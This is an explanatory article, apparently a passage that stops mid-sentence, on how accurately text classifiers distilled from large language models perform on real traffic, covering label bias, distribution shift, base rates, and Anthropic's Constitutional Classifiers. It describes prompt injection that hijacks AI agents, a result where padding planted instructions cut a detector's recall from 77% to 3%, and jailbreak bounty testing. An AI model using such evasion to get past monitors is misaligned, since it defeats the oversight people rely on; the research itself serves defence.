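# Whether classifiers distilled from large language models stay accurate in deployment, and how to check

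## How a classifier is distilled from a language model, and what accuracy means in use

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. To build one, developers traditionally collected thousands of examples and paid people to label them. A cheaper way is to have a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, write the examples or label existing texts, and then train a much smaller model on the result. Researchers call this knowledge distillation, and they call the LLM the teacher and the smaller model the student.

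Distillation is most attractive where real examples are scarce. A company that runs a chatbot may want to catch the rare conversations in which someone asks for help with a chemical weapon or shows signs of psychosis. It needs a small, fast classifier to check every message, but it has few real cases to train one on. So it trains the classifier on text that a language model wrote or labelled, then uses it on text that people write. The classifier may or may not be as accurate on that text, and "accuracy" can refer to several different measurements.

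### From a written definition to a threshold

Distilling a classifier begins with a written definition of the class, which must state in plain language what belongs to it and, just as usefully, what is close to it but doesn't belong. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a "constitution" written for classifiers at the AI company Anthropic, which classes purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

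The teacher then turns the definition into training examples. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a study of languages with little labelled data, describes a typical procedure in which the prompt includes ten randomly drawn human-labelled examples and the LLM writes similar ones. In that study, the same LLM then filters the new examples using criteria such as whether the text is entirely in the requested language. Such a filter can remove garbled or off-topic text, but it is less likely to remove examples that reflect the teacher's misunderstanding of the class, because the same model wrote them.

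The developer then trains the student to give each input a score and picks a threshold above which the system flags an item. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. Developers often set the threshold on data from the same source as the training examples, but the detection rate can fall short of the target even on new data from that source. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on synthetic records of AI agents at work, including some agents that an attacker had redirected by planting instructions in material they read. They set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new records from the same generator, one detector, a small recurrent network, flagged 68% of the attacks. Finally, the developer tests the student, usually on examples set aside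 before training.

This outline covers two recipes. In one, the teacher writes the inputs, and the label comes with the text because the teacher wrote it to order; the result is synthetic data. In the other, the developer takes real texts and asks the teacher only for labels, which gives LLM-labelled data. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, set out what LLM labelling does to the student. Write $x$ for a text and $y$ for its label. Real pairs follow $P(x)P(y|x)$: first a text turns up, then it has some correct label. The student learns instead from $P(x)P_S(y|x)$, where $P_S$ describes how the teacher labels. Its expected error splits, approximately, into two parts:

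$$\text{error} \approx KL(P \,\|\, P_S) + E\left[KL(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\right]$$

Here $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\hat{P}$ is the distribution the student learns. The first term is the teacher's own bias, which remains however many examples the teacher labels. The second is ordinary training error, which more examples can reduce. The effect of the teacher's bias varies greatly between teachers. On a product-categorisation dataset, students reached 96% accuracy when trained on the dataset's own labels, 93% with labels from a 7-billion-parameter LLM, and 66% with labels from a 3-billion-parameter LLM.

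Synthetic inputs add a further error because the distribution of text the teacher generates also differs from the real $P(x)$, as Lu and Smith note in a footnote. Labelling real text is therefore better in theory when there is a lot of it, but there often isn't for rare and dangerous requests.

Labels also come in two forms. A hard label is a single verdict. A soft label is a probability, say 0.7 for "harmful", and the student trains to reproduce it. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) set out the basic method with soft labels, in which the student minimises

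$$\mathcal{L} = -\tau^2 \sum_j \sigma_j(z_t/\tau)\,\log \sigma_j(z_s/\tau)$$

where $z_t$ and $z_s$ are the raw scores of teacher and student, $\sigma_j$ converts them into a probability for class $j$, and the temperature $\tau$, when it exceeds 1, flattens the probabilities so that the student learns more from the teacher's less favoured answers. The 2015 paper also recommends a small extra term that rewards the true label. The student usually can't match the teacher exactly, and it helps if it errs towards the right answer. That remedy needs true labels, of course, which are the thing in short supply.

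There is decent evidence for soft labels when the probabilities come from people. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained classifiers on either the full spread of human annotators' votes or only the majority vote. Across three datasets, training on the full spread gave equal or better accuracy, and the resulting classifiers were unsure where people disagreed. A teacher model's probabilities are different from human vote shares, and *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) warns that soft labels from a model risk passing on its biases in place of human uncertainty.

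### Three numbers that pass for accuracy

A developer who reports that a student is "95% accurate" may mean that it gives the same label as the teacher on 95% of inputs, the intended label on 95% of held-out synthetic examples, or the correct label on 95% of deployment traffic. Deployment traffic means the inputs the classifier receives in use, in their actual proportions. An operator wants to know the accuracy on deployment traffic, which nobody can compute from the training files.

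Agreement with the teacher is the easiest kind of accuracy to measure, but also the easiest to misread, because accurate models agree on many inputs even if neither learned from the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) calls this agreement fidelity and gives the example of three independently trained models that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of inputs. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%.

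In their experiments, a student's agreement with its teacher sometimes rose while its test accuracy fell. This happened when they distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design and added artificial images to the training set. When the teacher was a stronger ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy both rose, though accuracy rose only slightly. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and student performance, but its tasks included mathematical reasoning and instruction following, which are quite different from classification.

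With two classes, if the teacher is right on 90% of a set of inputs and the student agrees with it on 95% of the set, the student's accuracy on that set is between 85% and 95%. To calculate this range for deployment traffic, the developer would need the teacher's accuracy on that traffic, which is usually unknown too.

Accuracy on held-out synthetic data can make the student look better than it is, because machine-written tests tend to be easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had LLMs write new versions of two human-written reading-comprehension datasets. The new versions were often valid under the original guidelines, but they were easier for LLMs than the originals.

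Training and test examples from one generator also share its quirks. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture. Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar problem in text. They tested how well a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated attacked from harmless records, using a score where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.999 on held-out data from its own synthetic benchmark, but 0.520 on recorded agent runs from another benchmark. One clue was the token "2026", which occurred in 74% of the harmless training records and 5% of the attacked ones. Removing digits barely changed the score, so the giveaways must have been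 spread over many words.

### How deployment data can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which a developer built or tested a classifier and the data on which it runs. *Shift Happens* (2021) expresses this as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P_{old}(x,y) \neq P_{new}(x,y)$. The joint distribution factors as $P(x)P(y|x)$ or as $P(y)P(x|y)$, and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

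In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the correct label for any given input, $P(y|x)$, stays the same. This happens when a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs is given cartoons. In label shift, the class proportions $P(y)$ change while the members of each class look as they did before, so $P(x|y)$ is fixed. In flu season, for example, a clinic sees many more flu cases, but each illness has the same symptoms. In concept shift, $P(y|x)$ itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct label. For example, the same soft drink has different names in different regions of the United States.

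*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that label shift and covariate shift can overlap unless one adds further conditions. For instance, if the share of spam doubles, the overall mix of incoming mail also changes.

A student trained on synthetic data may face all of these shifts at once. The text a teacher writes when imitating users differs from what real users write, the developer may have requested equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and the teacher may read the definition differently from the people who review the flags. A change in inputs can make a threshold unusable. When Abbasi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on four domains of agent work and ran it on a fifth, whose tools were absent from the training data, it flagged 50% to 72% of harmless records, depending on which domain was held out. When trained on all five domains, it flagged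 12% to 32%.

A change in the meaning of labels is harder to notice. In the textbook's extreme case, every label flips but the inputs stay the same, so the change can't be detected from the inputs alone.

### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare classes, so developers report other measures. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses, or one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases. These measures all depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random harmless item, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

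Recall and the false positive rate each concern one class only, so a pure label shift leaves them unchanged. Precision also depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of deployment traffic that truly belongs to the class. With recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Take a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and run it on 100,000 messages at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Of the 100 true cases it flags 90. Of the 99,900 harmless messages it flags 999. Someone who reads all 1,089 flagged messages finds a true case in about 8% of them. The same classifier looks very different at other base rates:

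| Base rate | True cases flagged, per 100,000 | False alarms, per 100,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

When 1 in 1,000 items is positive, the classifier's overall accuracy is 99.0%, but a program that never flags anything would score 99.9%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes this point about trivial classifiers and adds that a stream of false alarms can lead staff to ignore the true ones. For precision to reach 50% at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

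Misses are harder to find than false alarms. A few people can read the 1,089 flagged messages, which include all 999 false alarms. The ten misses are among 98,911 unflagged messages, roughly one in every 9,900.

A classifier with a high AUROC can still have low precision. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Precision also varied with the choice of harmless examples, from 11.7% when all of them were ordinary records to 3.9% when all were hard negatives, meaning harmless items that closely resemble attacks. Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors, in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

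### Why oversight is a hard use

Real base rates in AI oversight can be near the bottom of that table. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the assistant risked severely distorting a user's beliefs, judgments or actions, and found each of these three kinds of distortion in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. These are estimates, and OpenAI cautions that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported figures considerably.

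People also disagree about the correct labels. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a monitor reads the early steps of a plan and predicts whether it will end in something unethical. Human annotators' agreement with one another on this task was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed more with the labels of the LLM that had generated the plans, at 0.62. The researchers take this as support for the LLM's labels, but they had dropped annotators who scored very poorly on the task, which probably raised the figure. When people disagree this much, measured accuracy depends on whose labels the tester used.

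Some inputs come from people trying to get past the classifier, as spammers do when they reword their messages. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the instructions planted in each attacked record, and the recall of their logistic regression fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the padded instructions would still have hijacked the agent, so a real attacker might gain less.

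## Ordinary text classifiers trained on LLM-written examples or LLM labels

Spam filtering, news sorting and sentiment analysis are easier to study than AI oversight, because researchers have thousands of real texts with human labels. They can train a student on a teacher's output, test it on text that people wrote, and compare it with a student trained on human-labelled data. Many report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of all classes with equal weight, so a classifier that ignores a small class scores poorly even when its accuracy is high.

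### When the teacher writes the examples

In an early study, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, write training sets for ten tasks. In the zero-shot version, the prompt gave the model a role, such as a film reviewer, and asked for a text with a given label. Further prompts asked for something more diverse. In the few-shot version, each prompt also contained a few real examples, drawn from a pool of 10% of the real training set. The researchers generated 3,000 texts per label and trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the result. For comparison they trained the same models on real data, trimming the larger set so that both were the same size. RoBERTa's macro-F1 on real test data was as follows:

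| Task | Real training data | Zero-shot synthetic | Few-shot synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 94.6 | 88.6 | 92.9 |
| Relation between two entities | 97.0 | 91.4 | 94.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 89.0 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| Spam in text messages | 97.3 | 93.5 | 94.0 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 91.3 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
| Irony in tweets | 74.0 | 57.8 | 83.3 |
| Emotion in tweets | 75.8 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
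| Sarcasm in headlines | 91.8 | 54.3 | 61.5 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 85.0 | 58.5 | 75.0 |
| Humour | 96.7 | 54.9 | 84.0 |

Crowd workers who compared the tasks in pairs judged the first four to be the most objective. On those four, students trained on zero-shot text trailed students trained on real text by an average of 5.8 points, compared with 24.4 points on the other six. Putting real examples in the prompt cut the gaps to 3.6 and 9.5 points, but a developer with almost no real examples is closer to the zero-shot setting. Irony is the exception, because the few-shot student beat the one trained on real tweets. Li and colleagues suggest that language models may be good at writing ironic tweets, but this is a guess.

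They found a similar pattern within tasks. In eight of the ten tasks, a student trained on zero-shot text became more accurate as they restricted the test to items with higher annotator agreement. The trend was weaker for students trained on real data. So the students tended to do worst on borderline cases, where people disagree.

Subjectivity may not explain the whole gap, though. Crowd workers who labelled the humour and sarcasm items agreed with one another barely more than expected by chance, yet RoBERTa trained on real data scored 96.7 and 91.8 on those tasks. Either the workers were careless, or the official labels follow patterns in the text that the workers didn't use. For example, the sarcasm headlines come from selected news sources, and a classifier may learn each source's style. GPT-3.5-Turbo probably couldn't have reproduced such patterns from a description of the task. If so,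 part of the gap exists because the classifier trained on its examples never learned patterns specific to one dataset, which would matter less in deployment.

A more recent experiment tests this for sentiment. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, generated training sets with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and trained RoBERTa-large on each. On SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, these classifiers were between 38.3% and 43.0% accurate, against 58.1% for one trained on human-written data. They then tested the same classifiers on Yelp reviews, which none had trained on. The classifier trained on human data scored 57.1% and the others between 37.6% and 44.1%. Its lead of at least 13 points on Yelp suggests that the human data had taught it more than the quirks of SST-5. The gap was just as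 large on a task where a tweet can carry several emotions at once.

These generators are newer than GPT-3.5-Turbo but small, so the results don't show how well a student would perform if trained on text from a 2026 frontier model. A better teacher might handle humour well enough to close much of the gap, but its text would still only approximate what real users write.

### Why a student can beat its teacher and still lose to human data

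The results in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* appear to show the opposite. The teacher, Meta's open model Llama-3 70B, wrote up to 200 examples per label in 11 languages. The tasks were classifying sentiment, topic and the intent behind a request to a virtual assistant, plus sarcasm in English. Small students trained on as few as 50 synthetic examples outperformed the teacher on average. With the full set, a fine-tuned multilingual RoBERTa beat the teacher by an average of 13 percentage points in languages with little training data, such as Welsh and Telugu, and by 5 to 6 points in English and German.

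However, the baseline here is the teacher's own zero-shot classification, whereas Li and colleagues compared their students with students trained on real data. A student can beat a mediocre teacher and still be worse than a student trained on human labels, as happened in the multilingual experiments. Up to about 100 examples, human and synthetic data were equally useful for fine-tuning. With more examples, the students trained on human data kept improving while the others levelled off. At 400 examples the gap reached 10 points in the languages with little or moderate training data, and 5 points in English and German. Training runs on synthetic data also failed more often, ending below chance.

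Languages and tasks account for much of the remaining difference. The students gained most where the teacher was a weak classifier. On intent recognition, with ten classes, they beat the teacher by up to 40 points in the languages with little data. On sentiment, which is very common in language models' training data, fine-tuned students never overtook the teacher, and in English and German they trailed it by 5 points. On English sarcasm, students beat the teacher by 12 points of F1 but trailed students trained on human data by up to 4. That gap is much smaller than the sarcasm gap in the 2023 study, but the human-data students here had a few hundred examples at most, while the earlier ones could have had thousands.

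The comparison with the teacher also slightly favours the students. The prompts used to generate the training examples included ten human-labelled texts, while the teacher's classification prompts included none. Some of the students' advantage may have come from those ten texts, which showed what real inputs looked like and how people had labelled them.

These results favour distilling a large model over prompting it on every message, particularly for unusual tasks. They don't show that the student is accurate, because a student can beat a teacher that is right 50% of the time and still be wrong on a third of real inputs.

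### The narrowness of generated text

Synthetic data probably stop helping partly because a language model asked for many examples of a class keeps writing similar ones. Li and colleagues measured how far each text lay from the others in its training set, and found that real texts were generally the most spread out and zero-shot texts the least. The spread shrank more for the subjective tasks, which fits the larger gaps there. Lago and colleagues had the same problem. They filtered out near-duplicates and often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed to match the size of the human datasets.

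Adding GPT-4-written examples to real training data had no clear effect in a health-text competition. In *UTRad-NLP at #SMM4H 2024*, Yamagishi and Nakamura (2024) worked on two tasks: finding tweets in which a parent reports a child's diagnosis, and finding posts that give the writer's exact age. Positive examples made up less than a third of the training data in both, so they had GPT-4 write 1,000 more for each task. F1 rose from 0.924 to 0.933 on the first task and fell from 0.936 to 0.923 on the second. They trained only one model per condition, so changes of about a point are weak evidence of an effect in either direction.

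The generated posts had about half as many distinct words as the same number of real positive posts, with 2,522 against 5,001 for the diagnosis task and 1,640 against 3,337 for the age task. The three age examples that Yamagishi and Nakamura print are all about birthdays and carry hashtags. People also mention their age when they ask a doctor a question, and much of the test data for this task consisted of Reddit posts about dry eyes and social anxiety. A student trained only on birthday tweets would probably have missed many of those posts.

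The F1 score for the diagnosis task also doesn't show that the balance of errors changed. Recall rose from 88.6% to 93.4%, while precision fell from 96.6% to 93.2%. The extra positive examples apparently made the classifier more likely to label text positive, and lowering the original model's threshold might have had much the same effect.

This evidence doesn't prove that narrowness causes the drop in accuracy, since generated texts differ from real ones in other ways too. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, came closer to a causal test. They generated training sets at seven levels of diversity, fine-tuned three language models on each set, and measured the loss on real test data. More diverse sets gave better models, but none matched a model trained on real data, and in one of the two tasks the more diverse sets also drifted further from the real distribution.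 The tasks were question answering and story completion, so the result applies to classifiers only by analogy. It suggests that asking a teacher for variety may produce text that varies in ways real text does not.

Lago and colleagues tried four prompting strategies, including one that asked for ambiguous examples, and found no consistent effect on how hard the generated texts were to learn. In their emotion data, the largest generator produced almost no examples of the kind that a student keeps getting wrong during training. Real traffic contains such examples, so a developer who tests only on generated text won't see how the student handles them.

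### When the teacher labels real texts

The second recipe avoids the problem of narrow text, because people wrote the inputs. Lu and Smith tested it on four English datasets, with two small teachers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Each teacher saw three worked examples in its prompt and labelled the training texts. Lu and Smith then trained RoBERTa on those labels, repeated the training five times, and compared the results with training on the datasets' own "gold" labels. The columns give the source of the training labels:

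| Dataset | Accuracy: gold | Accuracy: 3B teacher | Accuracy: 7B teacher | Macro-F1: gold | Macro-F1: 3B teacher | Macro-F1: 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.84 | 93.33 | 92.95 | 93.82 | 93.31 | 92.94 |
| Product categories | 96.26 | 66.05 | 92.74 | 96.23 | 66.62 | 92.88 |
| Political manifestos | 83.56 | 66.02 | 71.51 | 79.38 | 41.91 | 60.62 |
| Offensive tweets | 91.13 | 86.86 | 83.89 | 75.24 | 65.18 | 56.53 |

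The source of the labels hardly mattered for film reviews, though it did for product categories. On the last two datasets, which have classes of very unequal size, macro-F1 fell much further than accuracy. Lu and Smith checked the errors and found that both the teachers and their students did consistently worse on the small classes. This matters for oversight, where the small class is the one the developer wants to catch.

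The students' predictions also varied between runs. On the manifestos, students trained on gold labels gave the same prediction in all five runs for 82% of test items. The share was 50% with labels from the 3-billion-parameter teacher and 30% with labels from the 7-billion-parameter teacher, so a larger teacher didn't guarantee more consistent predictions.

Newer teachers do much better than models of this size. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, used GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5-122B to label German TikTok comments. The student classifiers had to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy, which is a subjective task. They were all tested on the same set of comments, each labelled by a majority vote of three to six people.

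Student models trained on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels roughly matched or beat those trained on 3,800 human labels. With 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four student models scored 2.4 to 4.5 macro-F1 points higher than with the human labels, and the fourth scored 2.2 points lower. The larger GPT-5.2 set cost $28, while the human labels cost $316. Students trained on the Qwen model's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels.

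The human baseline was modest, however, because each example in the human-labelled training set had a label from only one crowd worker, and the workers agreed with one another only moderately. GPT-5.2 may have matched the majority view more often than a single worker does. That would be a real advantage over cheap human labels, but it is little evidence of how GPT-5.2 compares with carefully checked ones.

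Human labels did better in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), where four student models scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher when trained on 1,497 human labels than on the same number of LLM labels. Using 11,451 LLM labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. With recent teachers, then, the average difference between human and LLM labels has become small and can go either way, but the remaining errors are far from random.

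### How the student inherits the teacher's errors

Suppose a teacher labels texts as harmful or harmless and gets each one wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of what the text says. For any kind of text, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the training examples will still have the correct label. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, a student that learns the more common label for each kind of text will be right, given enough examples. Now suppose the teacher is generally reliable but labels almost every request phrased as fiction as harmless. Most harmful requests phrased as fiction will then have the wrong label, so the student will learn to label them harmless, and more examples from the same teacher will reinforce the error.

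Real errors lie between these extremes. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared two kinds of error by deliberately corrupting training labels. Their student model sorted short messages into options, such as the support topic of a customer's message. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing the same number with the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from one training run. Even the second kind of error is milder than the fiction example, because about four-fifths of the labels for every option remained correct.

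Language models seem prone to the more damaging kind of label error. Khan and Misri had a second LLM relabel their test items, and it disagreed with the original label on 3.5% of them. On tasks that involved choosing among named options, in about half of the disagreements it picked the option that student models most often confused with the original label.

GPT-5.2's errors on the TikTok comments also clustered by topic. The share of border-control comments it labelled hostile was 49 percentage points higher than the share human annotators did, and the other LLM set-ups were off by 45 to 63 points. Hakimi and colleagues think that words about borders, combined with a negative tone, triggered the label regardless of the writer's stance. Too few comments were about border control to affect the overall scores, so a developer looking only at macro-F1 would have no reason to suspect a problem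 that could lead a platform to remove people's comments wrongly.

The wording of the question also affected these errors. When GPT-5.2 judged hostility in a single step, it labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile. When the prompt instead asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively, the figure fell to 34%, close to the human rate. A developer can fix this kind of error by rewriting the prompt, but only after comparing the model's labels with human ones.

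*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) provides some direct evidence that errors pass from an LLM teacher to its student, though on a related task, marking names in text. The LLM had also made an error at the same spot in 79% of cases where the student missed a name, and in 63% of cases where the student marked something that wasn't a name. Some overlap would occur anyway because hard passages are hard for every model, so these percentages overstate how much of the student's error was learned from the LLM.

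A student can also be more accurate than its teacher. In *Learning with Less*, Li, Nag and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa on labels from a LLaMA model for five datasets and scored both models against the true labels. The student scored about 5 points higher than its teacher on tweets about emotions and on scientific papers, 2 points higher on medical abstracts, and about the same on the other two datasets. Its accuracy rose further when it was trained only on texts where the teacher was confident and the student was not, though it still misclassified about a third of the emotion tweets. These gains are what one would expect if part of the teacher's error is random and averages out.

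Inherited errors may also be harder to catch, because the student model more often makes them with high confidence. Hakimi and colleagues found that students trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their mistakes with a confidence above 90%. The share was 11% to 30% for students of GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% for students of the Qwen model. Consistent labels are a plausible cause, since a teacher that always makes the same mistake produces no conflicting labels to lower the student's confidence. Platforms that send only low-confidence decisions to human reviewers would catch fewer of these errors.

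Mixing in human labels helps if the right texts are chosen for them. Lu and Smith first used human labels to replace those in which their 7-billion-parameter teacher had the lowest confidence, but accuracy on the manifestos and offensive tweets did not improve. They then ran the teacher several times with different examples in the prompt and used human labels for the texts on which its answer changed. Accuracy on the manifestos rose from 71.5% to 81.6%, close to the 83.6% reached with gold labels alone. The method requires several runs per text and can't detect a mistake that the teacher makes in every run.

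### Testing with the teacher's own labels

The researchers found all these errors because they had labels from another source. A developer without human labels may be tempted to have the teacher label the test set too. The student's score then measures agreement with the teacher, and any mistake they share is scored as correct.

Suppose 100,000 messages include 100 true cases, and the teacher labels 70 of them correctly but misses the 30 that make the request indirectly. A student that copies the teacher perfectly has 100% recall on a test set with the teacher's labels, although its true recall is 70%. If a better student also catches 20 of the indirect cases, the test counts them as false alarms. This lowers the better student's measured precision to 78%, so a developer using the test to choose between the two would pick the worse one.

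The TikTok comments show how large the distortion can be. In the sample that people also labelled, they agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 61% of the comments it had marked as hostile. A student that reproduced GPT-5.2's labels exactly would therefore have 100% precision when scored against those labels, but 61% when scored against the human ones. People surely mislabelled some of the disputed comments, since an independent expert disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on about 12% of items in a separate check.

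The problem is worse when the teacher has also written the test texts. Khan and Misri's student model classified 86.9% of held-out messages correctly, but one LLM had written both the training and the test messages, and no person had labelled any of them. The researchers acknowledge this and make no claim about real traffic. They screened the data with a second pass that chose an option without seeing the intended answer, and kept only the messages where that choice matched the intended answer. Such screening doesn't remove errors that both passes make, and it tends to drop borderline messages, which probably makes the test easier.

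In principle, a classifier's good score on synthetic data does not limit how high its error rate on real data can be. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an image classifier that does well on synthetic pictures but gets almost all real ones wrong, because it was deliberately trained on correctly labelled synthetic pictures and wrongly labelled real ones. Nobody would build such a classifier by accident, but a developer who chose between models using only synthetic pictures could not detect its failure on real ones.

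Even a careful study may rely on a language model to check for misses. Hakimi and colleagues used an LLM, Llama 3.3, to filter out comments that were not about immigration, which reduced 277,902 comments to 25,974. Any hostile comments that Llama discarded could not reach the human annotators or the test set. The researchers had GPT-5.2 check 500 discarded comments, and it found no reference to immigration in any of them. They acknowledge that human annotation would make the check stronger. Even if GPT-5.2 was right about all 500, up to 0.6% of the discarded comments could still be about immigration, at 95% confidence. That would be about 1,500 of the roughly 252,000 discarded comments. For comparison, GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 of the remaining comments hostile.

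## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on test data and on live traffic

Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic data to catch requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Such requests are far rarer than spam or film reviews. Anthropic has published how often the classifiers block users of its Claude models, and these are among the few public figures on how a distilled classifier behaves on live traffic. The figures are easy to misread because they come from several systems and measure different things.

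### From a constitution to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues start from a written constitution with one part on harmful content and one on harmless content. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising listed chemicals. The harmless part is much longer and names dozens of ordinary chemistry topics, such as cooking, batteries and water purification, along with topics unrelated to chemistry. Even making a fake ID counts as harmless, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons.

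The teacher is a version of Claude that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It writes queries for the categories in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another prompted model removes texts in which the teacher refused. To make the examples more varied, the researchers translate and paraphrase them, and disguise some in ways that people use to get past safeguards. They also add harmless queries and answers collected from outside contractors, so the classifier learns what harmless text looks like without seeing messages from ordinary Claude users.

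The students are also language models, much larger than the BERT-sized classifiers in the earlier studies. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the first ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later ones from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. One classifier scores the user's input. Another scores Claude's answer as it appears, estimating after each token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful. If either score crosses its threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

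Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from the harmless half of the constitution, keeping the contractors' pool in both cases, and found that these examples improved detection of attacks by over 40%. The likely reason is that a classifier that has seen few harmless chemistry questions gives them high scores, so the developer must raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, and more harmful requests then score below it.

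Generated harmless examples can also be too similar to harmful ones to label reliably. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, the researchers left out data from their automated attack generator because its supposedly benign examples resembled the harmful categories so closely that they made the labels noisier. Such hard negatives help a student model learn the boundary between harmless and harmful, but they are also the examples a teacher model labels least reliably.

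### From 44% of traffic to 0.38%

Outside testers first tried to break a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any question in the domain. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by the researchers' estimate. None of them got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

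That prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Requests for help with such weapons are very rare, so nearly all of these refusals must have been false alarms. Sharma and colleagues had chosen the design and thresholds to make the system hard to break, which contributed to the high refusal rate. Any mismatch between synthetic and real text would also have contributed, and we can't tell from this figure how much each mattered.

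Anthropic then enlarged the harmless constitution, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. With the same CBRN constitution, this improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic. The best-known figure, 0.38%, comes from the same method with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. That classifier had a narrower subject to look for, so its lower rate shouldn't count as a further improvement in accuracy.

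The 0.38% is also an increase over a baseline. Claude refuses some requests without any classifier, and on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That amounts to about 19 conversations. Treating them as independent draws, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0038 \times 0.9962}{5000}} \approx 0.09\%$$

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.21% to 0.55%. A sample of this size is good enough to show that the classifiers blocked well under 1% of conversations. It couldn't reliably distinguish this system from one that blocked 0.3%, and at a rate of 0.05% it would contain only two or three blocked conversations.

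### Setting a threshold on other people's conversations

Before measuring refusals on Claude's traffic, Sharma and colleagues had to choose thresholds, and for this they used proxy sets, which are datasets that stand in for deployment traffic. WildChat is a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. OR-Bench is a benchmark for finding out how often models refuse harmless requests. The researchers tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks in a test collection, subject to three limits:

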